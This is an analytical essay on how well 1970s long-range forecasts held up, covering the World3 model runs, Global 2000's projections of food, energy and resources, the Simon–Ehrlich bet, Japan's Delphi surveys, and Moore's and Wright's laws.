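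Nordhaus was less fair about living standards. The stabilised run in *Beyond the Limits* aims for industrial output of $350 per person, which the book compares to South Korea's. Nordhaus compared the $350 with South Korea's total output of $7,190 per person and said the plan would leave the world as poor as Somalia or Chad. Dennis Meadows replied that the $350 meant consumer goods in 1968 dollars. Nordhaus calculated that this still implied total output of only about $1,900 per person in 1990. However, *The Limits to Growth* had put American industrial output at about $1,600 per person when total American output was around $5,000, so industrial output was clearly only part of the economy. Nordhaus was wrong to compare it with total output, though *Beyond the Limits* had also defined it badly.

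Nordhaus's case is weaker for pollution. Companies pay for copper, so they have a reason to save it, but they can often pollute for free. He accepted that pollution could limit growth if governments failed to make polluters pay.

### Thirty years of data

Turner compared three runs with data for 1970 to 2000. He measured food by the calories available per person, industrial output by a UN production index, and services by electricity use and literacy. The table shows how far each run was above or below the data in 2000.

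| Quantity | Standard | Technology | Stabilised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 0% | 0% | −25% |
| Birth rate | +15% | +5% | −30% |
| Death rate | +40% | −10% | 0% |
| Food per head | −5% | +100% | +25% |
| Industrial output per head | +5% | +35% | +10% |
| Services per head | −5% to +30% | +35% to +80% | +45% to +90% |
| Resources remaining | −25% to −5% | 0% to +30% | −10% to +20% |
| Pollution | +15% | −55% | −55% |

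He also calculated the normalised root mean square deviation, which is the typical size of the error divided by the average of the data:

NRMSD = √(average of (model − data)²) / average of data

In Turner's comparison, the standard run's deviation from the observed data was below 20% for every variable except the death rate. The standard run fitted much better than the other runs, and Turner concluded that the world was on an unsustainable path.

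The standard run deserves some credit as a forecast. When Meadows and colleagues discussed resources, they expected 7 billion people in 2000, roughly what the growth rate of the time implied. Their model's figure was much closer to the actual population, although its birth and death rates were both too high and the errors cancelled out. Industrial output per head was growing by about 5% a year in the mid-1960s. Extending that trend to 2000 would have given a figure about three times too high, while the standard run was only 5% too high.

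But the collapse depends on parts of the model that had little effect up to 2000. In the standard run, about 72% of the original resources remained in 2000, so extraction still took only 5% of capital, the same share as it would have taken with double or unlimited resources. Pollution had roughly tripled since 1970, but in World3 that shortens lives by only about 0.2%. Population, food and industrial output up to 2000 would therefore have been almost the same whether the model later collapsed from depletion, later collapsed from pollution, or had no such limits.

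Turner argued that a serious flaw in one part of the model would have spread to the others and spoiled the fit. This is reasonable for the parts that were already affecting growth, but a mistake in the depletion curve above 5% could not have shown up by 2000. He acknowledged that the data did not fully confirm a collapse.

The technology and stabilised runs fitted badly largely because they assumed sweeping changes from 1975 that governments did not make. The poor fit therefore doesn't show what would have happened if governments had made them.

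### Measuring resources and pollution

Resources and persistent pollution, which cause the collapse in World3, are also the hardest quantities to measure. In *Understanding Global Systems Today*, Pasqualino, Jones and colleagues (2015) recalibrated the model for 1995 to 2012 and noted that its assumptions about both cannot easily be checked against the available data.

The fraction of the world's resources that remains depends on how much there was to begin with. Turner assumed that metals would not run short and counted only energy. He estimated the original supply at 60,000 to 150,000 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules), so 76% to 91% remained in 2000. He noted that this range roughly covered all three runs. The resource data therefore can't show which run the world is following.

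For pollution, he used the amount by which carbon dioxide in the air exceeded 300 parts per million. By 2000 this excess had grown to 2.7 times its 1970 level, close to the standard run. But this match does not test the harm that World3 calculates from pollution, because Meadows and colleagues designed that part of the model around poisons, not climate change. In the model, life expectancy falls by 10% when pollution reaches 40 times its 1970 level. For carbon dioxide, that would mean about 1,300 parts per million, roughly three times today's concentration. Climate scientists expect serious damage at much lower concentrations, and through different processes.

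### Later comparisons

Branderhorst (2020), in *Update to Limits to Growth*, a master's thesis that Turner supervised, compared data available in 2019 with four runs of the 2004 version of the model, this time including a run with doubled resources. She compared ten quantities, adding human welfare and ecological footprint. She measured pollution by plastic as well as carbon dioxide, and resources by metals as well as fossil fuels. For each run she calculated the error in the latest value, the error in its rate of change, and the NRMSD.

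The doubled-resources and technology runs fitted best, followed by the standard run and then the stabilised one. This differs from Turner's result partly because she used a later version of the model. She could not tell which of the two best runs fitted better, because several quantities diverge significantly only after 2020. She warned that a few more years of data could reverse the ranking.

She published the results in a journal under the name Herrington. *Update to limits to growth* (Herrington, 2021) concluded that the two best-fitting runs both indicate a halt to growth within about a decade, though only the doubled-resources run ends in collapse. She saw the close fit of all four runs as evidence of the model's accuracy. But the four runs lead to very different futures, so data that fit all of them aren't a strong reason to expect any one of them.

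*Recalibration of limits to growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) fitted World3 to about 50 years of data by having a computer vary 35 of the model's settings, one at a time, and keep the values that brought it closest. The combined NRMSD, a measure of error, fell from 0.332 for the standard run to 0.272. In the recalibrated model, resource depletion still causes a collapse, between 2024 and 2030, but pollution peaks about 50 years later than in the standard run.

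The new settings are a reason for doubt. One implies more workers than people of working age. Another lengthens the delay before pollution takes effect from 20 years to more than 110. The largest reported change is in the life of industrial capital, from 2 years to 15, but the 2-year figure looks like an error. If half of all capital wore out every year, industry could not grow even if it invested everything it produced. World3 normally uses 14 years, so the real change is small.

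The recalibrated model also fits some variables much better than others. Population has a normalized error (NRMSD) of only 0.02, but food per person has one of 1.1, slightly worse than before recalibration. Nebel and colleagues compared yearly growth rates for food, so an NRMSD of 1.1 means the model's typical error was larger than the average growth. They also used all the data to choose the model's settings, which left none for testing the result.

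Most importantly, they measured resources by the growth of fossil fuel consumption, which does not show how much fuel is left. When they started the fitting process with twice the resources, it settled on a different total supply and matched the data slightly better. The data therefore do not establish the size of the supply, which largely determines when collapse occurs in the model.

Later events have given the recalibration little support. The blog post *A New Calculation of Global Trends. Are we Close to Collapse?* notes that the recalibration implied a significant slump by 2025 and that world vehicle production has not followed its curve. World industrial output was still growing in 2025. Another post, *Limits to Growth Update*, reports a new evaluation that found the 1972 analysis right about the direction but too early, with changes more gradual than in the original run. A few years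 of growth can't rule out a collapse by 2030, but postponing the date each time it passes would make the model impossible to test.

The share of industrial capital used to obtain resources would be a better test than the total size of the economy. In World3 this share must rise far above 5% before depletion can stop growth, and none of these comparisons measured it. The increase should become noticeable around 2030 under Turner's lower estimate of energy supplies, and much later under his higher one.

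## Food, minerals and energy: the predicted shortages

The shortages that end growth in World3 are mostly still in the future, but many forecasters of the 1970s expected serious shortages of food, oil and other resources before 2000. They predicted quite accurately how much food the world would grow, but were badly wrong about its price and greatly overestimated how much energy people would use.

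### How forecasters arrived at a shortage

Forecasters usually extrapolated demand and held supply nearly fixed. In *Global 2000*, demand for food, metals and energy grew with projected population and output, but supply was much less flexible. According to Barney, farmers already used most of the good land and could add only 4% to the cultivated area by 2000, while oil output was approaching a geological maximum.

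This reasoning gives too little weight to prices, as Nordhaus objected in the case of World3. Higher prices reduce demand and also pay for exploration. Suppose that in 20 years people would want 50% more of a resource, at today's price, than producers would supply at that price. The price then rises until

1.5 × *p*^(−*d*) = *p*^*s*, which gives *p* = 1.5^(1 / (*d* + *s*))

Here *p* is the new price divided by the old one. When the price rises by 1%, demand falls by *d*% and supply rises by *s*%.

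In the first year or two people can change very little, so *d* and *s* are small. If both are 0.1, the price rises to 7.6 times its old level. Over 20 years people can replace cars, boilers and factories, and companies can open new mines, so *d* and *s* are larger. If both are 0.5, the price rises by only half. If better technology also lets producers supply 50% more at the old price, the price doesn't rise at all. A forecaster who judges the long run by the first years after a shock will therefore expect far too high a price.

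Barney writes that the agencies' projections all assumed that higher prices would reduce demand wherever supplies ran short, and that technology would keep advancing quickly. But the agencies expected extra supplies to become much more expensive, and this mostly did not happen.

### Food and water

The table compares some of *Global 2000*'s projections with what happened. The figures for outcomes are approximate and come mainly from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and US government statistics.

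| Quantity | Projection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Food output, 1970–2000 | +90% | about +90% |
| Grain harvest in 2000 | 2,142 million tonnes | about 1,850 million tonnes |
| Real food prices, 1970–2000 | +95% | between −33% and −50% |
| Malnourished people in poorer countries in 2000 | up to 1.3 billion | about 800 million |
| Fresh water withdrawals, 1975–2000 | at least +200% to +300% | about +40% |

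The agencies correctly forecast that food output would grow by 2.2% a year, but their price forecast was three to four times too high. Their mistake must therefore have been largely about the cost of production. They expected that higher yields would require more fertiliser, pesticides, irrigation and machinery, all of which depend on oil and gas, and that each addition would increase the harvest by less. But plant breeders kept raising yields, energy became cheaper again in the 1980s, and American and European subsidies encouraged farmers to produce surpluses. In 1980 Barney thought an updated projection would show less food and even higher prices, which would have made the forecast less accurate.

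The grain forecast was 16% too high, mostly because of the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe. The agencies expected farmers there to harvest 430 million tonnes in 2000, but the actual harvest was less than half that. After communism collapsed, people in the region ate less meat, so farmers needed less feed grain. World food output still matched the projection because production of meat, fruit and vegetables grew faster than grain production.

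The World Bank's hunger forecast was also too pessimistic. The agencies expected food consumption per head in sub-Saharan Africa to fall by about a fifth, but it rose slightly over the whole period, despite falling for part of it. In his foreword to the 1991 reissue, Carter wrote that the average African was eating 70 calories a day less than twenty years earlier, a drop of roughly 3%. The agencies were right that hunger would be worst in Africa and South Asia, and OTA found that the global modellers broadly agreed. The modellers thought regional food shortages were much more likely than a global collapse, and saw no physical reason why the world could not meet everyone's basic needs.

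The agencies expected water withdrawals to at least triple in 25 years. Withdrawals rose less than that because new dams and canals were expensive, many factories began to recycle their water, and farmers got more food from each litre. The price of water can't explain the error, because farmers, who use most of the water, rarely pay its full cost.

### Contradictions between the agencies

The agencies' models were not designed to work together, and some were inconsistent with one another. The food projections were based on the fish catch growing as fast as the population, while the fisheries projections showed it hardly growing at all. Barney accepted the fisheries projections and concluded that the food projections were too optimistic.

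The fisheries experts were wrong. The world caught and farmed about 70 million tonnes of fish in 1975 and about 130 million in 2000, an increase of about 85%, while the population grew by 50%. The wild catch rose to about 95 million tonnes, and fish farming grew roughly sixfold. Participants at a 1976 FAO conference had thought fish farming could grow five- to tenfold with enough money and technical help, but Barney expected pollution and a lack of investment to hinder this. Removing the contradiction as he suggested would have made the food forecast less accurate.

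Double counting was a more general problem. Each agency assumed that its own sector would get all the capital, energy, land and water it needed, and nobody added up the totals. Barney thought it very likely that the agencies had allocated some resources twice. The same river could irrigate crops in one projection and supply a synthetic fuel plant in another, and the same oil could be counted for both fertiliser and car fuel. OTA blamed narrow specialisation and poor cooperation between agencies, and listed proposals for a joint body to find inconsistencies and settle disputes.

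Barney concluded that the report probably understated the problems ahead, but that follows only if the agencies had estimated each sector's needs correctly. They overestimated world output in 2000 by about 13% and the demand for water by far more. These errors were larger than the double counting and in the opposite direction.

### Minerals and the Simon–Ehrlich bet

*Global 2000* correctly said that miners would need new discoveries and investment to maintain mineral reserves. It did not predict that any mineral would run out by 2000. At the projected growth in demand, the zinc reserves known in 1976 would have lasted 19 years. By 2000 miners had extracted about as much zinc as those reserves contained, but they had found so much more that known reserves were larger than in 1976.

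The demand forecasts were less accurate. The agencies expected demand for phosphate rock, the raw material of phosphate fertiliser, to grow by 5.2% a year, but it grew by about 1%. Their forecast for 2000 was therefore around 2.7 times actual demand.

In 1980 Julian Simon and Paul Ehrlich made a public bet on scarcity. Ehrlich consulted two colleagues, John Harte and John Holdren, and chose five metals: chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten. The bet covered the amount of each metal that $200 would buy in 1980, $1,000 worth in all. If the same amounts cost more than $1,000 in 1990, after correcting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich would. All five metals became cheaper in real terms, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

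Simon's supporters often treat the result of his bet as proof that resources are not becoming scarcer. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2009) tested this by repeating the bet for every starting year from 1900 to 1997.

| | 10-year bets | 25-year bets |
|---|---|---|
| Number of bets | 98 | 83 |
| Share won by Ehrlich | 61.2% | 59.0% |
| Average return for Ehrlich | 10.5% | 13.8% |

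The decade Simon and Ehrlich chose for their bet was one of the 15 worst possible for Ehrlich. Metals were expensive in 1980, after the boom of the 1970s, and a cartel that had supported tin prices collapsed in 1985. Scarcity is only one influence on prices over ten years, and Kiel and colleagues also list recessions, political upheaval and speculation.

Other reruns favour Simon. Kiel and colleagues cite a 2005 article by McClintick and Emmett, who found that Simon would have won five of the twentieth century's ten decades by large margins, as well as a single bet on the whole century. Mark Perry found that Simon would also have won from 1990 to 2000. Kiel and colleagues' results differ partly because they included every starting year and their data ended in 2007, during another metals boom.

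Kiel and colleagues show that Simon was lucky, but they don't show that Ehrlich was right. Each of their 98 ten-year bets shares nine years with the next, so the bets contain only about ten independent decades. The average return of 10.5% over ten years is 1% a year, and the 25-year figure is 0.5% a year. Incomes rose faster than that, so metals became more affordable on average.

### Oil and other energy

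The Department of Energy made the energy projections for *Global 2000* in late 1977. It stopped at 1990 because it thought the uncertainty beyond that was too great. The table compares the projections with approximate figures for actual use.

| Source | Projected for 1990 | Actual, 1990 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oil (million barrels a day) | 84.8 | 66 | +28% |
| Natural gas (trillion cubic feet) | 64.4 | 73 | −12% |
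| Coal (billion short tons) | 5.4 | 5.3 | +2% |
| Nuclear and hydroelectric power (billion kilowatt-hours) | 6,009 | 4,100 | +47% |

The department expected nuclear and hydroelectric power to grow by 226% from 1975, but they grew by about 120%. Most of the projected growth was nuclear. If the department's hydroelectric forecast was about right, its nuclear forecast was nearly twice what the world produced.

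Barney also reported that geological and engineering evidence suggested oil output would peak before the end of the century. Output did fall after 1979, but this was because people bought less oil. Power companies switched to coal, gas and nuclear power, and drivers bought more efficient cars. High prices also funded new fields in the North Sea, Alaska and Mexico. Output was rising again by the mid-1980s, reached about 75 million barrels a day in 2000, and was higher still in the 2020s.

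The forecast of a peak in oil production rested on an estimate that the world originally had about 2,000 billion barrels of oil. By the mid-2020s people had used roughly 1,600 billion, yet oil companies and governments still reported about the same amount in proven reserves. The original estimate left out most of the oil that later technology made worth extracting.

The department was even further off on price. After the 1979 price shock, it expected oil to cost $40 a barrel in 1995, in 1979 dollars. The actual price was about $8.

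### American energy use in 2000

The same pattern appears in forecasts for the United States alone. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compared forecasts of American energy use in 2000 with the actual figure of 103 exajoules, which was at the very bottom of the range in a government review of dozens of forecasts from the 1970s.

| Forecast | Energy use in 2000 (exajoules) | Error |
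|---|---|---|
| Resources for the Future, medium projection, 1963 | 141 | +37% |
| Last official forecast before the 1973 embargo | 201 | +95% |
| Revised official forecast, 1975 | 172 | +67% |
| Hudson and Jorgenson, 1979 | 168 | +63% |

The last forecast before the 1973 oil embargo projected that energy use would keep growing by 3.6% a year, because it had risen in step with the economy for decades. After 1973 it stopped doing so and grew by only about 1% a year.

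Hudson and Jorgenson's forecast is the most instructive because their prices were nearly right. They assumed oil would cost about $25 a barrel and electricity about 6 cents a kilowatt-hour (in 2000 dollars), but their econometric model still overestimated energy use by 63%. Craig and colleagues report that models of this kind produce the correct figure for 2000 only if energy prices are set several times higher than they actually were. The models used past relationships and could not show high prices leading to new technology. Much of that technology, such as better-insulated houses and more efficient engines, stayed in use after prices fell. Government efficiency standards had a similar effect.

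The 1963 forecast was close to actual energy use in 1980, but only because two errors cancelled out. Energy use grew faster than forecast until the embargo and more slowly afterwards. Hans Landsberg, the forecast's lead author, worked this out when he reviewed it two decades later. By 2000 the slower growth had made the forecast 37% too high. Koomey, Craig and colleagues (2003) praise Landsberg's review in *Improving Long-Range Energy Modeling* and complain that forecasters rarely look back at their own work.

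Amory Lovins came closest to the total. In the 1970s he described a "soft path" of efficiency and renewable energy, and his figure for energy use in 2000 was almost exactly right. But he expected energy use to be falling by then, when it was rising by 1.7% a year. He also expected no nuclear power, and far more renewable energy than the 7% share it supplied. He meant to show what was possible, not what was likely. His success is good evidence for his view that Americans could use energy much more efficiently, but weaker evidence of forecasting skill.

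More complicated methods were not clearly better. Craig and colleagues cite a study of electricity companies' forecasts from 1972 to 1982, in which econometric models did no better than extending trends and using judgement. They also describe how Will Keepin, a visiting researcher, almost exactly reproduced the results of a multimillion-dollar study with a hand calculator and some of the study's assumptions, so the model had added very little to those assumptions.

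### Nuclear power

Forecasters overestimated nuclear power mainly because they overestimated demand for electricity. In 1962 the US Atomic Energy Commission published a forecast to show that the country would need nuclear plants. The commission extended past growth in electricity use and assumed nuclear power would be cheap and supply a growing share of it. By the early 1970s it expected the United States to have about 1,000 reactors by 2000, but only about 100 were running that year.

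The engineer Chauncey Starr extended another trend. The share of American energy used to generate electricity had been growing by 2.6% a year, which would bring it to 50% in 2000. It reached 33%. At 2.6% a year, the share would have reached 100% in 2027. Craig and colleagues point out that it could never go higher than that, though Starr did not discuss where the growth would stop.

A small fall in growth can remove most of the need for new power plants. American electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, so companies had to nearly double capacity every ten years. At 2.5% a year, they would need only 28% more after ten years, which means building about 70% less new capacity. Since nuclear plants took about a decade to build, companies found in the late 1970s that they had ordered far too many. Construction costs also rose instead of falling, high interest rates made slow projects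 more expensive, and the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island increased public opposition. By the 1980s American companies had stopped ordering new reactors.

### Carbon dioxide

*Global 2000* was much more accurate about carbon dioxide. Barney expected the concentration in the air to be nearly a third above its preindustrial level by 2000, and it was 32% above. The forecast was fairly easy because carbon dioxide builds up slowly and stays in the air for a long time. Continuing the yearly increase of the 1970s would have given a rise of about 30%.

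The report deserves more credit for explaining why this mattered. Barney expected the carbon dioxide concentration to double after the middle of the twenty-first century, and warned that this could change rainfall and warm the middle latitudes by 2–3°C and the poles by much more. By the mid-2020s the concentration was about 50% above its preindustrial level and the world had warmed by more than 1°C. The Arctic had warmed several times faster than the global average, but most of Antarctica had not.

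This warning fits poorly with the forecast of an early peak in oil output, since scarcer oil would probably have meant lower emissions. High prices give people a reason to use less oil, but in most countries nobody had to pay for releasing carbon dioxide.

However, other problems without a market price turned out less badly than forecast. Barney predicted that poorer countries would lose 40% of their remaining forests between 1978 and 2000, but FAO surveys suggest they lost less than 20%. He also expected 15–20% of all species to die out by 2000. Nobody can check this for all species, because biologists have not described most of them, but far fewer than 1% of known bird and mammal species died out in that time.

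### Warnings that prompt action

Some of these forecasts may have failed because people acted on them, as Barney hoped they would. Craig and colleagues would count such forecasts as successes. But one could defend any failed warning this way, so the claim needs evidence.

The ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light, is the clearest case because we can follow every step from the warning to the result. Chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could damage the layer, and *Global 2000* repeated the warning. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit these gases and later to phase them out. Companies stopped making almost all of them, the amount in the air began to fall, and the ozone layer started to recover.

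Older forecasts of California's electricity demand proved too high, partly because of efficiency laws. In the 1970s the state's energy commission argued that demand would grow more slowly than those forecasts predicted, partly because nearly every home in the hot Sacramento valley already had air conditioning. According to Craig and colleagues, this type of analysis led to state and then federal efficiency laws, lower demand and the cancellation of many planned power plants. But some of the slowdown would have happened without the laws, since few homes in the valley still lacked air conditioning.

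There is much less evidence that *Global 2000* prevented the shortages it described. For *The Influence of Limits to Growth and Global 2000*, Lerner, Fujikura and colleagues (2016) reviewed the literature and interviewed eight people from government, universities and environmental groups. They found that the report made officials and environmentalists more aware of global problems and led to the founding of the World Resources Institute, a research organisation. But its effect on American policy was limited. The Reagan administration rejected its recommendations, and a 1983 resolution in Congress to follow some of them never passed. Most interviewees were sympathetic to the report and had no obvious reason to play down its influence.

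The timing also counts against this explanation. Real food prices peaked in 1974, six years before the report came out. American energy use hardly rose between 1973 and 1986, while the economy grew by about 40%, and much of this slowdown in energy use began before 1980. The oil shocks are a better explanation, because they gave drivers and factory owners a reason to save energy whether or not they had read a forecast.

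A fair test would compare places that acted on a warning with similar places that did not. Electricity use per person has stayed roughly flat in California since the 1970s while rising considerably in the rest of the United States, which is some evidence that California's policies worked. But the state also has mild weather on the coast, expensive electricity and little heavy industry, and a fair test would have to allow for these. Forecasters could make the test easier by publishing two forecasts, one assuming that governments act and one assuming that they don't.

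## Technology: predicting what would be invented and when

Most energy forecasters of the 1970s did not expect engines and houses to become as efficient as they did. Other forecasters of the time tried to predict new technology directly. They named many of the right inventions, most reliably in computing and communications, but they expected most of them too early and often misjudged how widely people would use them.

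### Possible, on time and in use

A technology forecast can claim that something will become possible, that it will happen by a certain date, or that many people will use it. A forecaster can be right about one of these and wrong about the others.

In the 1960s aircraft makers expected supersonic airliners within about a decade, and Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. But only 14 Concordes entered airline service, and none has flown since 2003. Similarly, a panel of Japanese experts expected in 1976 that people would be able to work at home to some extent by video telephone and fax from about 1998. A later official review found that this was already possible by 1996, but few office workers did it regularly until the 2020 pandemic.

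Japanese experts predicted the efficiency of solar cells more accurately than their price. According to Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, they correctly predicted in 1971 that solar cell materials would convert more than 20% of sunlight into electricity by 1984. In the next survey, they predicted that materials this efficient would cost a thousandth as much by 1995. Solar prices fell several hundredfold, but not until the 2020s.

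### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

The simplest way to forecast inventions is to have experts list them. In *The Year 2000* (1967), Kahn and Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (2002), Albright had eight judges from industry and universities rate each one from 1 to 5. The ratings were 1 for a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 for a good prediction that had come true, 3 for something that had not happened yet, 4 for a wrong prediction and 5 for an absurd one. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

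About 45% of the forecasts passed. About 80% passed in computing and communications, compared with about half or fewer in each of the other eight fields. The four highest-rated forecasts were cheap high-capacity communication, widespread business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and many uses of lasers. The four lowest-rated were human hibernation for hours or days, human hibernation for months or years, use of nuclear explosives for mining and power, and cheap ground-based missile defence.

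The pass mark was quite strict. A forecast failed if seven judges gave it a 2 and one gave it a 3. But this probably didn't distort the result much, because the futurist Andy Hines went through the same list and found that 49% of the innovations had clearly occurred by 2000, and he thought another 25% had come close.

Whether 45% is a good score depends on how sure Kahn and Wiener were. They wrote that one could find a responsible opinion giving each innovation "a great likelihood" of arriving before 2000, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. Muehlhauser's (2016) *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* considers two readings. Kahn and Wiener may have expected 90–95 of the innovations to arrive, or they may have thought that 90–95 of them each had a chance of perhaps 65–90%. Even if each had only a 65% chance, about 60 should have arrived.

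Muehlhauser favours the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which implies chances of between 17% and 83%. If the innovations on the main list were more likely than that, each had a chance above 83%. Muehlhauser concludes that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident.

He also gives reasons for caution. Many of the forecasts were vague, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", and the judges disagreed most about these. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely they thought the same innovations were, so there is no baseline for comparison. Kahn and Wiener also said their book was not meant to predict any particular aspect of the future. Muehlhauser thinks this disclaimer applies to their broad scenarios and not to the list, since they called the listed innovations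 probable.

### Japan's Delphi surveys

A Delphi survey puts the same questions to many experts in two or more rounds. After each round the organisers show the experts the group's answers, and some change their minds. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed the method in the 1950s. Japan's government has run a national Delphi survey of technology about every five years since 1971, each looking 30 years ahead. In the first one, 2,482 experts gave their views on 644 topics. The forecast for each topic is the median year, with half the answers earlier and half later.

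Japan's National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) had panels of specialists check the forecasts in the 1971 and 1976 surveys. *The Sixth Technology Forecast Survey* (NISTEP, 1997) reports that by 1996, 26% of the topics in the 1971 survey had fully come true and another 38% had partly come true. For the 1976 survey, the figures were 21% and 42%.

The panels left out topics due in 1997 or later unless they had already come true at least in part. This could have raised the success rate, but it hardly did. Of the first survey's topics due by 1995, again about 26% had fully come true and 64% at least partly.

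The results by due date show how good the experts were at timing. The table covers all the topics in the 1971 survey.

| Median forecast | Number of topics | Fully true by 1996 | At least partly true by 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| by 1980 | 29 | 45% | 86% |
| 1981–1985 | 212 | 37% | 76% |
| 1986–1990 | 244 | 20% | 59% |
| 1991–1995 | 75 | 9% | 35% |
| 1996–2000 | 47 | 9% | 26% |
| 2001 or later | 37 | 3% | 22% |

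If the experts' dates had been neither too early nor too late overall, about half of the topics due in 1991–95 should have arrived by their dates. Only 9% had fully arrived by 1996, or 35% on the generous count. Even among the topics due by 1980, fewer than half had fully arrived 16 years later. Topics with later dates were less likely to have arrived, which suggests that the experts had some sense of which would be harder. This comparison overstates their skill, though, because topics with earlier dates also had more years after those dates in which to arrive.

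The experts' doubts were informative. For 72 topics in the first survey, at least 30% of the experts answered that the technology would never arrive, and 81% of these topics were still entirely unrealised in 1996. In the second survey the figure was 90%, though there were only 20 such topics.

Much of the apparent success comes from topics that the panels rated as "partly" realized. They used this rating when some of a topic had come true, but also when its wording was too vague to judge. Yokoo lists 13 topics from the 1992 survey that another panel judged to have been partly realized more than five years early. One was space tourism around the earth, though only a handful of very rich people had paid to visit the International Space Station. Another was that human efforts would help balance the earth's heat budget, though the world was warming at the time. The lower figure is therefore a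 better guide to whether the forecasts were right.

*Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011), by the Japanese futures research institute 未来工学研究所, reports that the share of forecasts that had fully come true after 20 years also fell from one survey to the next, from 28% for the first to 10% for the fifth, which was conducted in 1991. The questions had become harder, so the experts had not necessarily become worse at forecasting. The share of topics with near-term forecasts fell from 24% in the first survey to less than 2% in the fifth. Later surveys also asked more often about widespread use, which depends on society as well as on engineers.

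The most recent check, 未来工学研究所's *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), covered 1,596 topics from the surveys of the late 1990s and 2001, together with unrealised ones from the fifth survey. Researchers first looked for press releases and news reports, then questioned specialists about the topics they could not settle, and took the results to expert panels. About 70% of the topics had come true at least in part, which is close to the figures for the older surveys but does not show whether they arrived on time. Yokoo explains that the 2009 check did not compare the predicted and actual years either, because it is often hard to say exactly when a technology arrived.

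The forecast dates for some technologies kept moving later. In the second survey, the date for a treatment to stop cancer from spreading was 1993. It moved to 1999 or 2003 in the third survey, 2002 or 2005 in the fourth, and 2007 or 2011 in the fifth, each time roughly 15 to 20 years away. In the ninth survey, of 2009–10, experts expected a drug by 2023 and its general use by 2032.

A median can also hide the forecasts of the people who are right. In the sixth survey, experts expected livestock to be cloned from body cells in 2015. Just after the experts answered, researchers in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep who was already seven months old. Yokoo thinks a few experts may foresee such a breakthrough, but the group's median doesn't show their answers.

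### NASA's outlook to 2000

In 1976 NASA published two studies that looked ahead to 2000. *Outlook for Space* set out what a space programme could do by then, and *A Forecast of Space Technology 1980–2000* extended trends in the performance of the equipment such a programme would need. The table lists some of the objectives in *Outlook for Space* and where each stood in 2000.

| Objective | Position in 2000 |
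|---|---|
| Better large-scale weather forecasts | achieved, largely with satellite data |
| Monitoring the world's crops | in regular use |
| Personal communication by satellite | possible, but with few users |
| Earthquake prediction | not possible |
| Solar power stations in orbit | none |
| Disposal of nuclear waste in space | none |

These were goals, so it would be unfair to count every unbuilt power station as a failed forecast. But they show that a technology can be possible without being widely used. Iridium, an American company, started selling handheld satellite phones in 1998 and went bankrupt within a year. Hundreds of millions of people had mobile phones by then, but those phones connected through masts on the ground, which were far cheaper.

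Both studies relied on the forecast that the Space Shuttle would soon make it cheap to reach orbit. NASA told Congress in the early 1970s that a flight would cost about $10.5 million, or about $55 million in 2010 dollars. Its 1973 plan called for 725 flights between 1980 and 1991, but the Shuttle made only 44. Each additional flight cost about $450 million, eight times the promised figure. The average cost per flight, including development and fixed costs, was about $1.5 billion.

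The Shuttle worked, though it first flew in 1981, two to three years late. The forecasts mainly overestimated how much it would be used, and this caused much of their error in cost. Most of the programme's spending went on staff and facilities that NASA had to pay for however often the Shuttle flew, so flights could be cheap only if the Shuttle flew every week. Customers wouldn't pay for that many flights unless the price was already low. Launch prices fell substantially only in the 2010s, when SpaceX began selling flights on a much cheaper rocket, several years before it first reused one.

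Trend extension worked much better for computer chips. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip had doubled every year. He expected the number to reach 65,000 by 1975, which was close to what happened. He then predicted that it would double about every two years. Continuing this trend from 65,000 in 1975 gives about 380 million components in 2000. The largest memory chips on sale that year had around 270 million transistors. The forecast was therefore right to within a factor of two after 25 years, even though the number had grown several thousandfold.

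### Moore's law and Wright's law

Moore's observation is an example of a more general rule, that the cost of a technology falls by a steady percentage each year:

cost after *t* years = starting cost × e^(−*mt*)

Here *m* is the rate of improvement. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright had proposed a different rule after studying how much labour it took to build aeroplanes. He found that the cost fell by a steady percentage each time the total number built doubled:

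cost = starting cost × (cumulative output / starting cumulative output)^(−*b*)

If the exponent *b* in Wright's law is 0.32, each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 20%. Progress depends on experience in Wright's law and on time in Moore's law.

Suppose a battery costs $100 and cumulative output grows by 25% a year. After ten years it has grown 9.3 times, or 3.2 doublings. If each doubling lowers the cost by 20%, Wright's law gives a cost of $49. That is a fall of about 7% a year, so the dates and prices alone would also fit Moore's law. If growth in cumulative output then slows to 5% a year, the two laws give different forecasts for the next ten years. Moore's law predicts that the cost will halve again, to about $24, while Wright's law predicts a fall of only 15%, to about $42.

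Which law is correct matters for policy. If Wright's law is correct, a government can make a technology cheaper by buying more of it, whereas if Moore's law is correct, the technology will get cheaper anyway.

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Béla Nagy, Doyne Farmer and colleagues tested these laws and several others on cost and production data for 62 technologies, including chemicals, electronics and energy equipment. For every possible starting date in each technology's record, they fitted each law to the data available up to then, forecast the later costs, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs.

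Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but Moore's law was almost as good. Production of most of these technologies had grown at a fairly steady rate, and when that happens the two laws give nearly the same answer, as in the battery example. The test therefore can't show that experience causes costs to fall, because production may equally have grown as a result of the product getting cheaper.

The errors grew with lead time. Nagy and colleagues measured them on a logarithmic scale, so forecasting double the actual cost counted as the same size of error as forecasting half of it. The square root of this error rose by about 0.025 for each extra year of lead time.

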